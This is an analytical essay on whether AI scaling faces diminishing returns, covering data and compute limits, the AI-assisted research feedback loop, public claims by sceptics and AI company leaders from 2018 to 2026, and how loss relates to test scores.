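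Some of the obstacles are physical or political. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip. Stanford HAI estimates that AI data centres had 29.6 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, close to New York state's peak demand. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

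Suppose all of this stopped growth in the number of chips and the power to run them, but chips still became 1.26x more efficient each year as old ones were replaced. Without better algorithms, the reducible loss would fall by 3.5% a year. If algorithms also became 3x more efficient each year, it would fall by 19% a year. Under these assumptions, whether progress seems to stall when the building boom ends depends almost entirely on whether algorithms keep improving.

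### Running out of text

The stock of human writing is a different kind of limit, because money can't expand it much. Under the Chinchilla recipe, training text should grow roughly as the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold each year, a developer needs about 2.2 times as much text each year and 56 times as much after five years. Leading models already train on tens of trillions of tokens. Stanford HAI cites Epoch projections that, under certain assumptions, developers will use up the available stock between 2026 and 2032.

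Suppose the amount of training text stopped growing while models kept getting larger. When compute is divided optimally between model size and text, the formula's term for limited text makes up 55% of the reducible loss, and larger models can't reduce that term. They could remove at most the other 45%, which is about two and a half years of progress at 22% a year. After that, more compute would barely lower the loss. This is the most direct way to get something like a stall from a scaling law while compute is still growing.

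But that calculation assumes developers can't get more out of data in other ways. One candidate is synthetic data, text that AI systems write. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that it can fully replace human text in pre-training. Mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster, but the model ends up no better than one trained on human text alone. Synthetic data does help in the later stages of training.

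Progress can also come from better selection of training text. Stanford HAI's example is Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4. Stanford HAI credits careful pruning and removal of duplicates for the model's "comparable" results on several benchmarks. "Comparable" overstates the result on at least one of them, a high-school mathematics competition on which its chart gives 78.1% for Olmo 3 and 92.7% for Grok 4, though 78.1% is still very good for a model of that size.

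People also disagree about how data and algorithms are related. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues' view that most algorithmic progress makes data go further, in which case data need not become a bottleneck. They also cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, the 3x a year from algorithms depends partly on the supply of good data and could slow with it.

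### Research effort has diminishing returns too

Algorithms don't improve by themselves. People have to find the improvements, and this can get harder as they go. Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard model by the economist Charles Jones, which can be written as

yearly improvement in A = L^λ × A^φ

where A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the number of researchers, λ describes how much extra researchers help, and φ describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is 0, a team of fixed size adds the same amount every year. Efficiency goes from 1 to 2, then 3, then 4, and the growth rate drops from 100% to 50% to 33%. If φ is exactly 1, growth stays at a constant percentage. Only above 1 does progress speed up without more researchers.

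According to Cunningham and colleagues, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which means that steady growth there requires more and more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues add that studies of software and AI algorithms reach the same conclusion when they exclude any help from AI. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also think that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. According to the summary of their work in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last.

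The 3x yearly gain from algorithms has also required more and more researchers. Staff at the leading companies is growing by an estimated 2x to 3x a year. A company with 1,000 researchers that tripled its staff every year would need 59 million after ten years. The number of human researchers can't keep growing at this rate for long, so further algorithmic progress depends heavily on whether AI systems can do the research instead.

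### Can AI supply the research effort?

If better AI speeds up AI research, and faster research makes better AI, the process forms a loop. Cunningham and colleagues ask when such a loop would produce "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up with no growth in compute or human labour. They multiply the strengths of its three links:

1. More efficient algorithms raise capability. Making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 ECI points.
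2. More capable AI adds to research effort, by an unknown percentage per ECI point.
3. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient. Efficiency and research effort have both grown about 3x a year, so they assume that 1% more effort eventually brings 1% more efficiency.

The loop sustains itself if each 1% gain in efficiency leads to at least another 1% gain. This requires each ECI point to add at least about 15% to research effort, since 0.065 points × 15% per point is about 1%.

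To estimate the real figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that a related model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required at least a ninefold increase.

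At 9%, a 1% gain leads to a further gain of about 0.6%, then another of 0.35%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. The loop would then more than double the effect of each improvement people make, but progress would still depend on someone supplying new inputs.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, because it is the staff's own estimate and labour is only one part of research. They cite a survey by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4x to 2x. If those figures applied to the same 16 points, each point would correspond to a gain of 2% to 4%, and the loop would be about 3.5 to 7 times too weak.

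This overlaps with an estimate by the futurist Ramez Naam, who argued in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He relies partly on OpenAI's records of how its models perform on real research tasks. He also argues that each rise in AI capability should speed up research by less than the one before, and that faster progress takes exponentially more compute and money. As of September he saw no acceleration in measured progress, but METR disagreed in a later report on Anthropic. Naam's follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, extends the argument to large numbers of AI agents working in parallel.

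Naam expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology", including superhuman ability in fields such as formal mathematics where a computer can check the answers. He also expects AI systems to improve themselves without human help at some point, but he doubts that this will lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough. These views are consistent because rapid progress can continue despite diminishing returns if inputs grow quickly enough, whereas runaway progress requires that returns not diminish around the whole self-improvement loop. If his factor refers to the same quantity as Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, a 1% gain produces a further gain of only 0.1% to 0.2%, and nearly all progress still comes from added compute and human effort.

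These numbers could change quickly. Cunningham and colleagues expect the research value of an ECI point to rise, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their third link may also be weaker than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than 3x a year and algorithms aren't improving faster to match, the return on effort is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

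Even a loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it. If training has two necessary stages that each take 50 hours of computing, and AI can improve only the second, the total can't drop below 50 hours, so efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Progress might also speed up only on tasks that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, while broader abilities improve at their old pace.

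Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI can fully automate AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would then be much faster than today, even without a runaway feedback loop. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, thinks that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI suddenly became very good, with many easy discoveries left for a persistent searcher. If he is right, the past difficulty of finding ideas would be a poor guide to the next few years.

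But faster progress would not necessarily accelerate until its curve became vertical. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that some growth is faster than exponential and still never reaches that point. To reach it, the time taken by each round of the loop must shrink rapidly towards zero, which is hard to achieve as long as each round includes a training run that takes weeks or months.

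### Do better algorithms need more compute?

In one row of the table at the start of this section, compute stops growing and algorithms keep improving 3x a year. Arguments for a runaway loop on fixed hardware rely on the same assumption, which may be false. Some algorithmic improvements help only large models. If these account for much of the progress so far, a halt in compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress.

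Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. The usual model is capability = A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. They replace it with

capability = min(A, T) × T

With T at 10, raising A from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because there is too little compute for the better algorithms to use. Doubling T to 20 then raises capability to 400. They consider the usual model misspecified, based on the evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, but don't claim that reality is as extreme as the replacement model.

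Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that the problem is real and asks how large it is. His analysis turns on a ratio, r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

This ratio is the third link in the loop described by Cunningham and colleagues, who put it at about 1. In the models that Davidson discusses, a value above 1 leads to an explosion on fixed hardware, and a value below 1 leads to a fizzle. If part of the measured growth in efficiency happened only because compute was also growing, the numerator is too large for a world where compute has stopped growing.

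He gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and another in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵, using newer algorithms. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the company records an efficiency gain of about 3.3x. To measure the gain for the fixed-hardware case, it should instead train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ operations. If the older algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5x. The growth rate, and therefore r, is then about a quarter lower.

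Davidson guesses that the correction is small in practice, because AI companies probably measure their algorithms every few months. Compute grows only modestly between measurements, so it inflates the apparent value of a new method only slightly. Over several years and a thousandfold rise in compute, the same method could look far better than it did when researchers discovered it.

His guess is about the companies' internal figures, so it may not apply to the public estimate of 3x a year that Cunningham and colleagues use. Because r is so close to 1, even a modest correction could change whether it is above or below 1. The companies could settle much of this by training their newest algorithms at last year's scale and publishing the result, and Davidson asks them to release this kind of data.

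## What do sceptics and optimists mean by the phrase?

People who talk publicly about diminishing returns seldom say which input or measure they mean, so readers usually have to infer the claim from the evidence they cite. Several of the best-known sceptics also make a fifth claim, that language models have a ceiling. They mean that these models will never reach a certain level of ability, however much they improve.

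### Thompson's argument about cost

Neil Thompson, Kristjan Greenewald and colleagues used the phrase in its strict sense in "Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns", a September 2021 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. They studied image recognition, where dividing the error rate by k should in theory take about k⁴ times the compute, but had taken about k⁹ times in published results. Halving the error rate therefore took about 2⁹, or 512, times the compute instead of 2⁴, or 16, times.

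They extrapolated from the trend at the time that researchers would reach a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in 2025. Doing so would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. Nobody would pay that much for a small improvement in photo labelling, so they argued that researchers would have to find more efficient methods or accept slower progress.

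This is a claim about diminishing returns, with a conditional claim about a slowdown, and it specifies both an input and a measure. The ninth power applies only to one image test, though, and is not evidence of the exponent for text.

### Gary Marcus, 2018 to 2024

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has used nearly every version of the claim. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and that he had anticipated this in 2012. His best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, appeared in *Nautilus* in March 2022, two years after Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws.

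Marcus made two objections to those laws in the essay. First, the laws describe how well a model predicts words, which he distinguished from genuine comprehension. Second, they are observations rather than laws of nature and could stop holding, as he thought Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He then suggested that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". His evidence was that models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on measures such as truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also cited a Google paper that found larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy.

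That is evidence of a stall on particular measures, which is compatible with a loss that keeps falling as the scaling laws predict. It held up poorly as a forecast about reasoning and common sense, because OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later. An anonymous forum summary of a later Marcus post, *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, lists the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 among the "huge leaps".

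In Leah Hoffmann's interview *'Not on the Best Path'*, from around the end of 2024, Marcus said that he introduced the phrase in the 2022 essay, and that everybody replied, "No, we're not reaching diminishing returns. We have these scaling laws." But Kaplan and colleagues had written in 2020 that their own scaling laws implied diminishing returns, and Thompson and colleagues had used the phrase in a title in 2021. If people did answer Marcus that way, they were also wrong about what the scaling laws implied.

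The disagreement makes more sense if Marcus was using the phrase in its everyday sense, where "the point of diminishing returns" is the point at which more effort stops being worthwhile. A power law alone has no such point, because its returns diminish smoothly from the first unit of compute onwards. The point exists only once someone compares the gain with its cost, as Marshall's farmer did when he decided that one more hoeing was only just worth it. Two people can therefore agree on every number in a scaling law and still disagree about whether developers have reached that point.

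### Why Marcus expects a ceiling

Marcus also has a deeper argument that doesn't depend on returns. He told Hoffmann about a 1998 experiment in which he trained a small neural network to output the same number it received. He wrote the numbers in binary and trained the network only on even ones. It handled some new even numbers correctly but failed systematically on odd ones.

Every even number in binary ends in 0, so none of the network's training examples had a 1 in the last place, and adding more even numbers would not have changed that. Marcus concludes that neural networks are good at filling in between their training examples but poor at going beyond them. If he is right, more data of the same kind can improve a model for years without fixing this weakness. He favours combining neural networks with older AI methods that apply explicit rules.

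One reply to Marcus is that a developer can add odd numbers to the training data. Much of scaling has consisted of widening what the training data covers, and a gap that looks like a design flaw may close once the data includes the right examples. This reply is incomplete, because people sometimes have to deal with cases for which nobody has collected examples, but it does show why the limits of scaling are hard to locate in advance.

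His test for it is the "comprehension challenge" he proposed in 2014, in which an AI system watches a new film and answers questions about it, such as why a character did something or why a line is funny. He told Hoffmann that models managed this some of the time but nowhere near as reliably as an average person, and that he would be "genuinely impressed" by one that could do it with films outside its training data. A test like this is necessary because continued improvement on other tests can't refute the claim that there is a ceiling.

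### April 2024: a claim about the pace

In *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* (April 2024), Marcus disputed a claim about the rate of progress by Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School. Mollick had written that the capabilities of language models were doubling every 5 to 14 months. Marcus replied that the study Mollick linked to instead showed how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance was falling.

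Marcus was right about that. Halving the compute requirement every 5 to 14 months is an efficiency gain of 1.8x to 5.3x a year, a range that includes the 3x a year that Anson Ho and colleagues estimated for pre-training. Each halving doubles effective compute, which is an input. With Chinchilla's exponent, each doubling of effective compute lowers the reducible loss by about 10%, which does not amount to a doubling of capability. Mollick made the sceptics' usual mistake in reverse by assuming that a fast-growing input meant an equally fast-growing output.

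Marcus's own evidence was that models had improved much less since GPT-4 than in the steps before it. According to the anonymous summary, he compared GPT-4 with newer models such as GPT-4 Turbo on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and on the *New York Times* word game Connections, and found the trend flattening. This is evidence of a slowdown over about a year, but weak evidence about returns to compute, because OpenAI had presented GPT-4 Turbo as a cheaper model, not as the product of a much larger training run. A developer that spends a year making its best model cheaper may improve its performance only slightly, even if returns to scaling are unchanged.

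Marcus also used the word "plateau" in the subtitle, and others drew the same conclusion more firmly. In October 2024 a commentator in Fortune (2024) wrote that the diminishing returns from each new model were "making it clear that we're nearing the top of the S-curve". An S-curve rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off at a maximum. But shrinking gains don't prove that a maximum exists. If each new model gains half as many points as the last (12, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on), the total gain will never exceed 24. If the gains are instead 12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on (12, 6, 4, 3), the total has no limit. The two sequences are identical for the first two models and still look similar after four.

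### The dispute of November 2024

The argument reached a wider public in November 2024, just after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said on a podcast that although companies were adding chips at the same rate, "we're not getting the intelligent improvements at all out of it". Taken literally, that describes a stall despite rising inputs, but it was a spoken remark, and he may only have meant that the improvements were disappointing.

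On 9 November The Information, a technology news site, reported on Orion, the model OpenAI was then preparing. Employees who had tried it said it was better than earlier models, but by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some thought it might not reliably beat its predecessor at tasks such as coding. The site's editor, Amir Efrati, wrote on X that Orion "shows how GPT improvements are slowing down".

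Marcus responded with a post headed *CONFIRMED: LLMs have indeed reached a point of diminishing returns* (2024), quoting both men. Andreessen had described a stall and Efrati a slowdown, and Marcus presented both as confirmation of diminishing returns. He also wrote that "scaling is running out". *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall* (2024) credited Marcus with coining the "wall" phrase, and the journalist who wrote it had made a similar prediction that June.

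Reuters published its own account on 11 November, in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another company, said that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Sutskever had been one of the most influential advocates of scaling, so his remark carried more weight than further criticism from Marcus. But it concerned only one stage of training. He also told Reuters that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever", which suggests he did not think scaling was finished.

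Bloomberg extended the story to three companies on 13 November. It reported Orion's missed target, which Sumner had picked up at Econlib, and said a coming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic's planned Claude 3.5 Opus was reportedly doing better than the company's older model, but by less than staff had expected given its size and cost. These cases resemble the imaginary company that scored 67 when its scaling law predicted 70, because scores still rose and the complaint was that they rose too little.

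It is less clear whether this was below-trend scaling, because none of the three articles included a loss figure, a compute figure or a fitted curve, and their sources were mostly unnamed employees. An "internal expectation" might have been a scaling-law prediction or a manager's hope that the next model would impress customers as much as GPT-4 had. The reports are good evidence that people inside the companies were disappointed, but they don't establish that a scaling law had failed.

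Some of the coverage went further than its evidence. Futurism's *Road Block* (2024) reported that gains from making models larger were slowing down, "and that's if they're yielding any significant gains at all". The quoted clause suggests that progress may have stalled, although The Information's sources had said that Orion was better than the models before it.

### How the companies replied

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that "there is no wall". He was denying that progress had stalled, which the news reports had mostly not claimed, and he didn't say whether Orion had missed its target. By then OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, so Altman could have been thinking of progress from a different kind of training. Overall progress can continue even if a pre-training result is disappointing.

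Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a fuller answer in a podcast interview with Lex Fridman released the same day as the Reuters article. He recalled that people had found reasons at every stage why scaling was about to stop, and each time researchers had found a way forward. He thought scaling would probably continue, but admitted that nobody had a theory to guarantee it. His argument was essentially an extrapolation from the previous decade, which gives it some force, but it would have been equally persuasive just before a real failure of scaling.

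A week later Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said at the company's Ignite conference that scaling laws were empirical observations, like Moore's law, rather than physical laws. Marcus had made the same comparison in 2022 as a warning, but Nadella saw it as a reason to keep looking for new methods. He pointed to the extra compute that reasoning models use before they answer.

In a post of 5 December, quoted in Mind Matters (2024), Marcus took Nadella's remarks as a public acknowledgement of diminishing returns. In the same post he quoted The Information's report that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had confirmed that gains were getting harder to achieve. The technology writer Casey Newton answered Marcus with a column criticising the "phony comforts" of AI scepticism.

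OpenAI had already conceded diminishing returns in its 2020 paper, if that was the concession Marcus wanted. Pichai's remark was about how hard the gains were to get, which doesn't by itself mean that progress had slowed.

Sutskever made his claim more precise that December in a talk at NeurIPS, the field's main research conference. He said that the current form of pre-training would end because compute was growing but data was not, since there is only one internet. This claim about the supply of text is the "data wall" that Sumner had mentioned.

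### LeCun and Hooker

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, makes the purest ceiling claim. In February 2023 he wrote that on the highway towards human-level AI, the large language model "is an off-ramp". He thinks a system needs an internal model of how the physical world behaves in order to plan, and that it won't get one by learning to predict text. This could be true even if language models keep improving, so rising test scores are weak evidence against it. Evidence that language models had learned to plan in unfamiliar physical situations would be much stronger.

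Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led research at the AI company Cohere, argues in her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing quickly. Small models now often beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier, so size has become a poor guide to ability. She expects more progress from better data, better methods and the way people use models after training.

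Hooker's examples are mostly evidence of algorithmic progress. When a small new model beats a large old one, researchers have moved to a better scaling curve, and a large model trained with the new methods might be better still. That weakens the case for making models bigger with old methods, but it doesn't show whether returns along the new curve are worse. Her stronger point is that scaling laws forecast loss fairly well but are less reliable for the abilities that people pay for. A company that invests billions based on a loss curve may be relying on a link between loss and ability that nobody has established.

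### Altman concedes diminishing returns

In February 2025, the same month that OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, Altman published an essay called "Three Observations". He wrote that the intelligence of a model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". As a formula, this is

I = a + b log₁₀ R

where I is intelligence, R is resources, and a and b are constants. The imaginary company's scores followed the same rule: every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount, b, so each added dollar buys less than the one before. Few sceptics have put diminishing returns so starkly.

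Altman also wrote that the gains were continuous and predictable, so he conceded diminishing returns while denying both below-trend scaling and a stall. His formula is more favourable to scaling than the Chinchilla formula, in which each tenfold increase reduces loss by only 70% as much as the previous one. But he didn't specify a unit for intelligence, and without one nobody can check whether each tenfold increase brings the same gain.

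A companion claim does most of the work in his case for investment. Altman wrote that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". Suppose that each tenfold increase in resources raises intelligence by one step:

- If each step makes the model 5 times as valuable, the value per dollar halves with every step.
- If each step makes it 10 times as valuable, the value per dollar stays the same.
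- If each step makes it 20 times as valuable, the value per dollar doubles.

"Super-exponential" means that the multiplier itself rises, perhaps from 5 to 10 to 20. Spending that looks foolish at first would pay off later, even though each unit of compute always added less intelligence than the last. Altman therefore saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

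The logic is sound, but the essay gives no measurements to support its premise, and Altman runs a company that depends on the investment. The available figures don't settle the question. Lynch's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts the estimated value of generative AI to American consumers at $172 billion a year by early 2026, with the median value per user tripling in a year. Global corporate investment in AI rose by 130% in 2025, to $581.7 billion. Value per user grew somewhat faster than investment, but the two figures cover different populations and periods, and neither is tied to how much more capable the models became.

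### "No walls in sight"

The dispute over pre-training started again when Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Responding to the popular belief that scaling was over, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that the team had improved both pre-training and the stages after it. He said the difference in pre-training between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 was as big as the team had ever seen, with "no walls in sight".

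Vinyals went further than Altman had in his post a year before. He denied a slowdown as well as a stall, even in pre-training, the stage that the 2024 reports had called disappointing. But his claim is about the gain from one model to the next, and we can't work out the return on a unit of compute from it because Google didn't publish how much compute it had used. If Gemini 3 took ten times as much as its predecessor, an equally big jump would fit Altman's logarithm, whereas if it took only twice as much, the team had found much better methods.

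A week later Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that the field was returning to an age of research, now with much bigger computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything by itself. He and Vinyals can both be right, because a team can get a large gain from pre-training by doing new research on it, which is roughly what Vinyals said his team had done.

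### Two Stanford reports from 2026

Two Stanford reports from 2026 seem to contradict each other. One is the AI Index, an annual collection of data that supplied several figures in earlier sections. The other is from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The AI Index began as an idea within AI100, and Stanford HAI now publishes the Index and hosts AI100.

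Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) lists as one of its main findings that "AI capability is not plateauing". OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) describes it as "accelerating, not plateauing". The main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for a model to fix, on which the best score rose from 60% to near 100% in a single year. Lynch adds Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, where the success rate rose from 20% to 77.3%. On a set of cybersecurity problems, the success rate rose from 15% in 2024 to 93%.

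These numbers are strong evidence against a stall but weaker evidence for acceleration, which can only be shown by comparing at least two periods. A rise of about 40 points in one year is fast, but it is an acceleration only if the rise was smaller the year before. And once models score near 100% on a test, it can't record much more improvement, even if the models keep getting better. Stanford HAI acknowledges part of this problem in its chapter on technical performance, where it warns that progress is outpacing the tests and that people increasingly question the tests' reliability.

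The improvement was also uneven. Lynch writes that AI still lagged in areas including video understanding, telling the time, multi-step planning and financial analysis, and robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks. LeCun and Marcus could cite several of these weaknesses.

In the AI Index, Stanford HAI also found a stall in an input. The parameter counts that companies report have levelled off near 1 trillion, while training compute has kept rising. Reported model size alone is a poor guide to whether scaling has ended, because the developers of the most capable models often don't publish their parameter counts, and they can spend extra compute on more text or on later training.

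The AI100 panel published its report on 10 November 2026. Smith (2026) reproduces its twelve main conclusions in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. The panel credits scaling with the chief advances in generative AI over the past five years, but says the approach "is running into data and compute constraints", so the most advanced work is turning to reasoning and to extra compute at inference. Its last conclusion calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and says that if that pace continues, "we should expect the next five years to surprise us just as much".

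The AI Index measures how far test scores rose, while the AI100 panel warns about the inputs to training. Those inputs can become scarce or expensive while scores continue to rise, particularly if developers use compute in other ways, as the panel expects them to. Compute used at inference still counts as scaling, so the panel is partly describing a change in where companies scale.

Neither report rules out a recent slowdown. A five-year average could be unprecedented even if the final year was weak, and the AI Index, published in April, uses data mainly from 2025. The panel expects further surprises "if the current pace is sustained", but its own warning about data and compute is a reason to wonder whether it will be.

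### One report, four headlines

News outlets covered the AI100 report very differently. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, led with the warning about inputs, that new high-quality data is running short and compute for frontier models costs too much. By her account, the panel thinks future progress will depend on better algorithms, longer reasoning and a move away from ever-larger models. This is close to the position of Hooker, who was one of the panel's twelve members.

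The headline is a fair, if colourful, paraphrase of half of one conclusion, but it omits the other half, about reasoning. Someone who reads only the headline could easily take "scaling is running out of road" to mean that progress in AI is stalling, whereas the panel wrote nearly the opposite about the pace of development.

Lynch, writing for Stanford's own institute, chose "The World Has Changed" and described a technology that had advanced faster than either expectations or governance. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) led with fake photographs and cloned voices. The German press release, idw's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026), said that AI had reached the mainstream and was changing society. Its translation of the conclusion about scaling is a little stronger than the English. "Stößt an Grenzen" ordinarily means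 that something is reaching its limits, whereas a company can run into constraints and work around them.

Constantin also reports the panel's judgement that "AI is not yet paying its way", because by late 2026 its economic effects had not shown up in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. This bears more on Altman's claim about value than on his claim about the logarithm. If value does grow super-exponentially with intelligence, the large returns might still be ahead.

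### What would refute each claim

Better data on pre-training could settle some of these arguments. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026) that in November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its pre-training had improved over time and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity is e^loss, so a model with a loss of 1.900 has a perplexity of about 6.7, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.7 equally likely tokens. A loss of 1.838 gives a perplexity of about 6.3.

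Perplexity scores from models released over time can show a slowdown or a stall in pre-training. Outsiders would also need to know how much compute was used to train each model to check for diminishing returns or below-trend scaling. No perplexity score can refute a ceiling claim like LeCun's, because he accepts that language models may become excellent at predicting text.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | What would refute it |
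|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues | September 2021 | Diminishing returns, and a slowdown unless methods improve | Error rates halving for far less than 500 times the compute, with the same methods |
| Marcus, in Nautilus | March 2022 | Possible stall on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense | Larger models of the same kind doing clearly better on those measures |
| LeCun | February 2023 | Ceiling below human-level AI | A language model that plans as well as a person in unfamiliar physical situations |
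| Marcus | April 2024 | Slowdown since GPT-4, perhaps a coming plateau | Later models gaining as much per year as earlier ones, on tests with room at the top |
| Andreessen, quoted by Marcus | November 2024 | Stall despite more chips | Any clear gain from models trained on more chips |
| Sutskever, to Reuters | November 2024 | Plateau in results from scaling up pre-training | A large gain from a bigger pre-training run, measured before later training |
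| Bloomberg's sources | November 2024 | Results below expectation at three companies | The companies' own forecasts, if the models had matched them |
| Altman, on X | November 2024 | No stall | A year or more without improvement in the best models |
| Altman, "Three Observations" | February 2025 | Diminishing returns in intelligence, but rapidly growing value | Smaller gains from each tenfold increase in resources, or value that lags far behind spending as models improve |
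| Hooker | 2025 | Unreliable link between training compute and performance | Forecasts from compute that hold for useful abilities over several generations |
| Vinyals | November 2025 | No slowdown in pre-training gains | Pre-training results showing a smaller gain than in earlier generations |
| Stanford HAI | April 2026 | No plateau in capability | Flat scores on several tests that models have not nearly solved |
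| AI100 panel, as listed by Smith | November 2026 | Constraints on data and compute, with an unprecedented pace over five years | Ample new data and affordable compute, or an earlier five-year period with faster progress |

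## Does a small gain on a test mean a small gain in ability?

A few extra points on a test can mean a small gain in ability or a very large one. Suppose four successive models answer 90%, 95%, 97.5% and 98.75% of a test's questions correctly, and each also attempts long runs of similar questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Gain in points | Error rate | Length of run with a 50% chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
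| 1 | 90% | – | 10% | 6.6 questions |
| 2 | 95% | 5 | 5% | 13.5 questions |
| 3 | 97.5% | 2.5 | 2.5% | 27.4 questions |
| 4 | 98.75% | 1.25 | 1.25% | 55.1 questions |

Each model makes half as many mistakes as its predecessor, so progress is steady when measured by error rate. Returns are diminishing when measured by accuracy, because each gain is half the one before. They are growing when measured by the length of an error-free run, because each new model extends the run by more questions than the last one did.

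The measure that matters depends on how the model is used. Someone who asks a model an occasional quiz question would barely notice the difference between 95% and 97.5%. An editor who has to correct every mistake would have half as many to correct. A company that wants a model to carry out dozens of steps unsupervised would care most about how often it completes them all without an error.

### From loss to usefulness

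Loss measures a model's usefulness only indirectly. It is an average over every token, including many easy ones, while a test answer may depend on only a few. With the original Chinchilla coefficients, increasing training compute from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations lowers the predicted loss by 0.062 nats, but that figure doesn't show which tokens improved. If the gain were spread evenly over all tokens, the probability of each correct token would rise by about 6%. If it were spread evenly over only 1% of tokens, the loss on each would fall by 6.2 nats, enough to raise the probability of a correct token from 0.1% to 49%.

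Marking answers as right or wrong further distorts the measurement of ability. Suppose a model always gives its most probable answer. If the right answer's probability rises from 5% to 40% while a wrong answer stays at 45%, the score doesn't change. Another small rise that puts the right answer ahead then changes the mark from wrong to right.

Completing a real task usually takes many correct steps and a sensible plan. Even then, the result is useful only if somebody needed it and can check it more easily than they could do the work themselves.

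### Does loss predict test scores?

Researchers disagree about how well loss predicts scores on "downstream" tasks, meaning tests of what a trained model can do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, went up and down, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

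The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, models trained on the RedPajama collection reached a given score on one question-answering test at a higher loss than models trained on C4, another collection of web text. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code instead.

Some of the irregularity comes from the experiments rather than the models. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, one group of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, but a trend appeared in another group with a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques for measuring and fitting might remove some of the difficulties.

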